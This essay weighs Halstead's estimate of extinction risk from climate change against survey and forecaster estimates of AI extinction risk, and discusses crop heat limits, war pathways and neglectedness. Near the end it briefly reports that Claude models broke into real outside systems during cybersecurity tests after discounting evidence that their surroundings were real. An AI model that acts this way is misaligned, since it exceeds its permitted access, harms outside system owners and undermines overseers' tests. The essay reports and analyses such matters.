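He thinks these figures could be wrong by up to 6°C either way. They support the claim that some farming would survive 10°C of warming, but not his later statement that crops in the major producing regions would stay below lethal limits at that level. In the figures, Málaga, Houston and two Indian cities have reached those limits by then.

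They fit still less well with MacAskill's "best guess" that even 15°C of warming would not take crops past lethal limits in most regions, a claim that Torres (2022) criticizes in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*. By 15°C, six of Halstead's ten cities have lost their growing season, and Halstead himself concludes that farming in North America would be over. Only northern Europe, northern China and Russia could still be farmed. Halstead did not check whether the soils in newly thawed land are suitable for farming, and he left out drought and pests.

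A reader who commented on Torres's article pointed out a more basic problem, that crops can survive heat and still fail to set grain. According to this reader, the risk assessment MacAskill relied on reports a near-complete loss of yield when the temperature at flowering reaches about 30–34°C, far below the lethal limit. Halstead treats such lower thresholds as pauses, after which the plant resumes developing. That is true of leaves, but a plant that misses its chance to set grain may not get another that season.

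If the limit is 34°C instead of 40°C, each figure in the table's summer column falls by 6°C. A crop that flowers in a Moscow summer would reach its limit after 7°C of local warming instead of 13°C. Guangzhou's summers would already be too hot, yet farmers around the city harvest rice every year. Farmers can time their planting, and a hotter Russia would have longer springs and autumns in which crops could flower. The objection therefore shows that Halstead's figures are too high, though nobody has worked out by how much, but it doesn't show that harvests would fail everywhere. The few models that go as far as 6°C of warming suggest yield losses of 20–50%. Halstead finds it hard to construct a realistic case in which climate change cuts food production by more than half. A loss of half could starve billions of people but would leave enough food for billions of others.

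Growing food also requires people to work outdoors. Halstead uses estimates by Jonathan Buzan and Matthew Huber (2020), who applied standard safety guidelines for work in the heat and assumed that nobody moves or adapts. They estimate that labour capacity in the tropics would fall to 40% of its potential at 5°C of warming and 20% at 8°C. Halstead extends their curves to 13°C and expects outdoor work to be nearly impossible in the tropics and about half as productive in temperate regions. Machines, night work and air-conditioned cabs would restore some of the lost capacity. Poor countries would be least able to afford these measures, but a northern refuge with tractors would need few farm workers.

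### The critics' case for collapse

Torres asked two academics about these claims. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022), a blog post that sides with Torres, reprints their answers. Timothy Lenton, director of the Global Systems Institute at the University of Exeter, called the sentence about 15°C "complete nonsense". He said that even 3°C of warming would pose major challenges, because the zones suited to people and farming would move.

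Lenton co-wrote the best-known research on this, *Future of the Human Climate Niche* (2020). It found that by 2070, with high emissions, rapid population growth and no migration, a third of humanity would live at average annual temperatures above 29°C. Today such temperatures occur on only 0.8% of the land surface, mostly in the Sahara. Halstead replies that annual averages don't show how much variation people already live with. Temperatures in Delhi range from 8°C on winter nights to 40°C on summer days, and 4°C of warming would take them outside that range only in parts of May and June. This is a fair answer for 4°C of warming, but it has little force for 15°C, the level Lenton was addressing.

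Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that 10°C of warming would be a mass extinction event in the long term and faster than any warming in the geological record. Billions of people would face sustained lethal heat, and billions would probably have to move. He called it "silly and simplistic" to rule out collapse because farming remains possible in some places. As a reply to MacAskill, this seems right, because governments, trade and power grids might not survive the displacement of billions of people even if farms in Russia and Canada did. But Kemp was talking about the collapse of civilisation and the loss of many species, both of which could happen without every human dying. The fact that some people could still grow food remains a good argument against human extinction.

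A collapse would, however, remove some of the protection Halstead relies on, most clearly air conditioning. He quotes a former resident of Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, one of the hottest and most humid inhabited places on Earth, who said that the state oil company kept repair crews on call day and night and treated a broken air conditioner as urgently as a fire. Only a rich society with a reliable grid can live that way. Fewer than 10% of households in South Asia have air conditioning, and in the economic scenario Halstead considers most plausible, few people there or in Africa would get it. In a city that depended on air conditioning, a long power failure during a heatwave past the survivability limit could kill a large share of the population.

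Tractors, irrigation pumps and fertiliser factories also need fuel and spare parts, so survivors in the north might have to farm without them, on poor soil and in dangerously hot summers. Farming this way would support far fewer people than Halstead's estimates imply. Even so, farmers fed hundreds of millions of people before any of this technology existed, and a small fraction of that number would be enough to prevent extinction.

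## Comparing the extinction risk from climate change with that from AI

Even if heat is very unlikely to kill everyone, effective altruists need to know how climate change ranks against other threats. They most often compare it with AI.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. He meant these as order-of-magnitude estimates, and said each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three.

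In 2022, Halstead estimated a much wider gap. He struggled to get the direct risk from climate change, the chance that the physical effects of warming kill everyone, above 1 in 100,000. He compared this with a chance of about 4% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which he inferred from the median answers in a 2017 survey of several hundred AI researchers. His figures make AI about 4,000 times as dangerous as the direct effects of warming, whereas Ord's make it 100 times as dangerous as climate change.

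The estimates differ partly because Ord and Halstead counted different things. Ord included any existential catastrophe, even one with survivors. Halstead's 1 in 100,000 covers only extinction and leaves out indirect risk, the chance that warming leads to an existential catastrophe through something else, such as a war. But it covers all future time instead of one century.

### What an extra dollar would do

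Halstead's case for working on AI also depends on neglectedness, meaning how little money and work already go into a problem. The first money spent on a problem usually pays for the most useful work, so an extra donation tends to do more good when the problem is neglected. Halstead wrote that philanthropists spent about $10 billion a year on climate change and society as a whole spent about $1 trillion. He then asked readers to imagine that only a few hundred people cared about climate change and society spent $1 million a year on it. He said the other global catastrophic risks were in at least as bad a position.

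The $1 million figure is rhetorical, since one foundation, Open Philanthropy, was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year to AI safety. Climate spending has also grown, and the Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion in 2023.

But Halstead's conclusion could hold even if the AI safety budget were much larger. If each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same share of its risk, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the risk divided by current spending. If AI safety received $1 billion a year and climate change $1 trillion, an extra dollar would reduce risk more if spent on AI safety, unless the risk from AI was less than a thousandth of the risk from climate change.

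The weak point is the assumption about doubling, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of AI safety research lowers the chance of extinction, or whether it lowers it at all. People do know how to spend money to lower emissions, for instance by building solar farms and power lines.

Halstead's ranking applies only to extra effort, meaning what a person should do with their time and money given what everyone else is already doing. He says that how society should divide its whole budget is a different question. He wants governments to spend more on climate change, and he helped set up a climate fund that has moved millions of dollars to charities. He would like other risks to receive comparable attention, without taking any away from climate change.

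### What researchers and forecasters estimate now

Newer surveys have superseded the 4% figure. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one question, they asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without setting a deadline. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers.

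The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked narrower questions. In a 2022 tournament, it recruited AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. Its latest results, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026 and concern a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

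| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| 29 AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

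The 2026 figures would overstate the risk of extinction if read as extinction risks. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction was a quarter of their median for a disaster that kills over 10% of people. If the same ratio held for the 2026 panel, its answers would imply an extinction risk of roughly 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on how fast AI advances.

The panel's median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of such a disaster this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The remainder covers climate change, nuclear war, natural pandemics and every other cause. The five-year window lowers climate change's share, because most deaths from warming would be spread over decades.

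All of these numbers depend on how researchers ask the question. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. Respondents also gave machines a 50% chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question.

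AI researchers' worries look different when the question doesn't mention extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers suggest they are not. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of respondents saw more benefits than risks and only 9% saw more risks. This doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

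Researchers may have become more worried since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger. Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade above 10% (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, CBS News, 2026).

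*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to regulate AI or slow it down. These people chose to speak out and were answering different questions, so their estimates are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks.

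Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Their answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' answers probably repeat published human estimates and add no independent evidence.

### Physical limits and expert judgement

Halstead's climate figure combines physical limits with guessed odds of extreme emissions.

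The AI figure is mostly expert judgement, although experts can draw on some observed behaviour of AI models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Such incidents show that capable models can be reckless, but they provide little basis for estimating the probability that AI kills everyone.

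There is no known physical limit on the harm AI could do. A high plateau can protect people from lethal heat, but not from an AI system trying to find them.

This lack of a limit is hardly evidence that the risk is high, because there would be no such limit whether AI turned out to be deadly or harmless. It only removes one way of showing that the risk is tiny. The probability still depends on how capable AI systems become, what they try to do and whether people can stop them.

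### Unequal standards of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* that effective altruists' estimates of existential risk are often far higher than the evidence supports. Ord's climate figure is one of his early examples, and he raises similar doubts about estimates of the risk from AI.

His criticism suggests a problem with Halstead's comparison, which estimates the two risks in different ways. For climate change, Halstead looks for a mechanism by which warming could kill the last survivors in Siberia, finds none and concludes that the risk is tiny. For AI, he accepts a survey median without asking for a mechanism. If he had also used a survey of climate scientists for the climate risk, their median might have been well above 1 in 100,000 too, because people seldom give such small numbers in surveys.

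A defender of the comparison can reply that the two risks call for different methods. Researchers can use physics to work through the climate case in detail, but nobody can yet analyse AI in that detail, whether to show that it is safe or that it is deadly. Donors still have to decide where to give, and expert judgement is better than nothing.

Thorstad's objection is a good reason to distrust the ratio of 4,000 to 1, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI poses the greater risk. Halstead's estimate of the direct climate risk is a hundredth of Ord's estimate for climate change. If close study cut Ord's AI estimate by the same factor, it would fall to 1 in 1,000, still far above Halstead's best guesses for climate change.

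Nobody knows whether close study would have that effect. The Forecasting Research Institute had people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical examine each other's reasons. Neither group moved much, and their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 remained about 20 percentage points apart. Resolving one of the best short-term questions they identified would narrow that gap by only about one point. Their estimates for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm in that time, such as causing a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40%.

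### Catastrophe by way of war

Many climate researchers worry less about heat killing everyone than about how societies might react to fear and hunger. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp, Timothy Lenton and nine others, argues that scientists have neglected the worst cases. It describes how famine, extreme weather, disease and conflict could worsen one another, and how a damaged climate could stop societies recovering from another disaster. It calls for a research programme on these dangers but does not estimate the probability of extinction.

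Halstead tried to estimate the risk from one such route, in which climate change causes a war between great powers that leads to an existential catastrophe. His best guess is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to reach an estimate above 1 in 1,000. He sees little connection between warming and the disputes most likely to set the United States against China or Russia, such as the status of Taiwan. His model therefore assumes that all the risk comes from India's conflicts with Pakistan and China. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and dispute their border, and around 40% of workers in each country are in farming.

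Water is a less likely cause of war than people often suppose. One study Halstead cites found no formal war over water between 1948 and 2000, and far more cooperation than conflict. Refugees are a stronger reason for concern. In a 2008 statistical analysis by the political scientist Idean Salehyan, an extra 100,000 refugees raised the chance of a military dispute (including threats as well as fighting) between two typical neighbours by about one percentage point, from a baseline of 1.2%. Halstead expects most people displaced by weather to stay in their own country. That is reasonable for moderate warming, but much less so if large parts of South Asia became dangerous to live in.

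In his pessimistic case, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them. Conflict between the two countries in turn accounts for 10% of the AI risk that great-power war creates:

1/3 × 20% × 10% ≈ 0.7%

By this route, climate change accounts for less than 1% of the AI risk from great-power war. The same calculation gives 2% for biological risks, because Halstead assigns 30% of those to India and Pakistan.

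In this model, a war does most of its lasting damage through AI, engineered diseases and technologies not yet foreseen. A lower estimate of AI risk than Halstead's therefore also lowers the estimate of indirect risk from climate change. This makes it hard to use the model to rank climate change above AI, even on pessimistic assumptions.

But the model covers only one route, and Halstead bases it on the amounts of warming that now seem plausible. It omits what Kemp and his colleagues fear most, which is several kinds of failure spreading together in a much hotter world. Halstead admits that there is almost no research on many of the quantities he had to estimate. His 1 in 1,000 is a judgement, much like the AI figures, and not an upper limit.

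He also replies more generally that greater direct risks tend to have greater indirect ones. For example, he expects advances in biotechnology to disrupt politics and the world economy far more than warming will. This is plausible as a rule of thumb, but warming could be an exception because it puts pressure on every country at once and lasts for centuries. The smallest gap between these estimates for AI and climate change is between the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI and Halstead's pessimistic 0.1% for climate change, a ratio of only about four.

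### Deaths short of extinction

A threat can kill enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes this point in *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks From Climate Change Found*, a post defending Halstead. The blogger calls claims that climate change will end the world harmful misinformation that leads people to despair or stop listening, but still expects climate change to kill many millions. Bentham's Bulldog puts the high end at around 5 million extra deaths a year and says that even 1 million would make cutting emissions very important.

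Halstead maintains that AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war are more pressing than climate change even for someone who cares only about the present generation. For AI, whether this holds depends heavily on whose estimate of the risk one accepts. A million climate deaths a year until 2100 would come to about 75 million. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of losing all 8 billion people alive today is equivalent to about 30 million deaths, and a 3% chance to about 240 million. AI disasters that left survivors would add to both AI figures. On the superforecasters' estimate, climate change could well kill more people than AI, and the case for putting AI first would then rest mainly on its neglectedness. Longtermists, who also count future generations, would reach a different answer.

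Readers who discussed the post online argued mostly about how sure anyone could be that climate change is not an existential risk. One wrote that a few hours' work could show that it is not. Another thought extinction improbable but did not see how such reasoning could justify more than 99.9% confidence, and found Halstead's odds for runaway warming too low to defend. The first reader then settled on 99.9% to 99.99% confidence. By the end, the two disagreed mainly about whether a risk of 0.01%, ten times Halstead's figure for direct risk, counts as existential.

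One reader made the more basic complaint that Halstead relied on some outdated or discredited papers, and recommended the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead. This reader pointed out that researchers rarely study the worst cases, so the lack of a consensus that extreme impacts are likely doesn't mean researchers agree they are unlikely. Someone replied that the panel's latest report didn't seem to address human extinction directly. Another reader thought that crop failures and famine could kill up to 600 million people over several decades, even with less than 3°C of warming, but still agreed with Bentham's Bulldog that climate change would not cause extinction.
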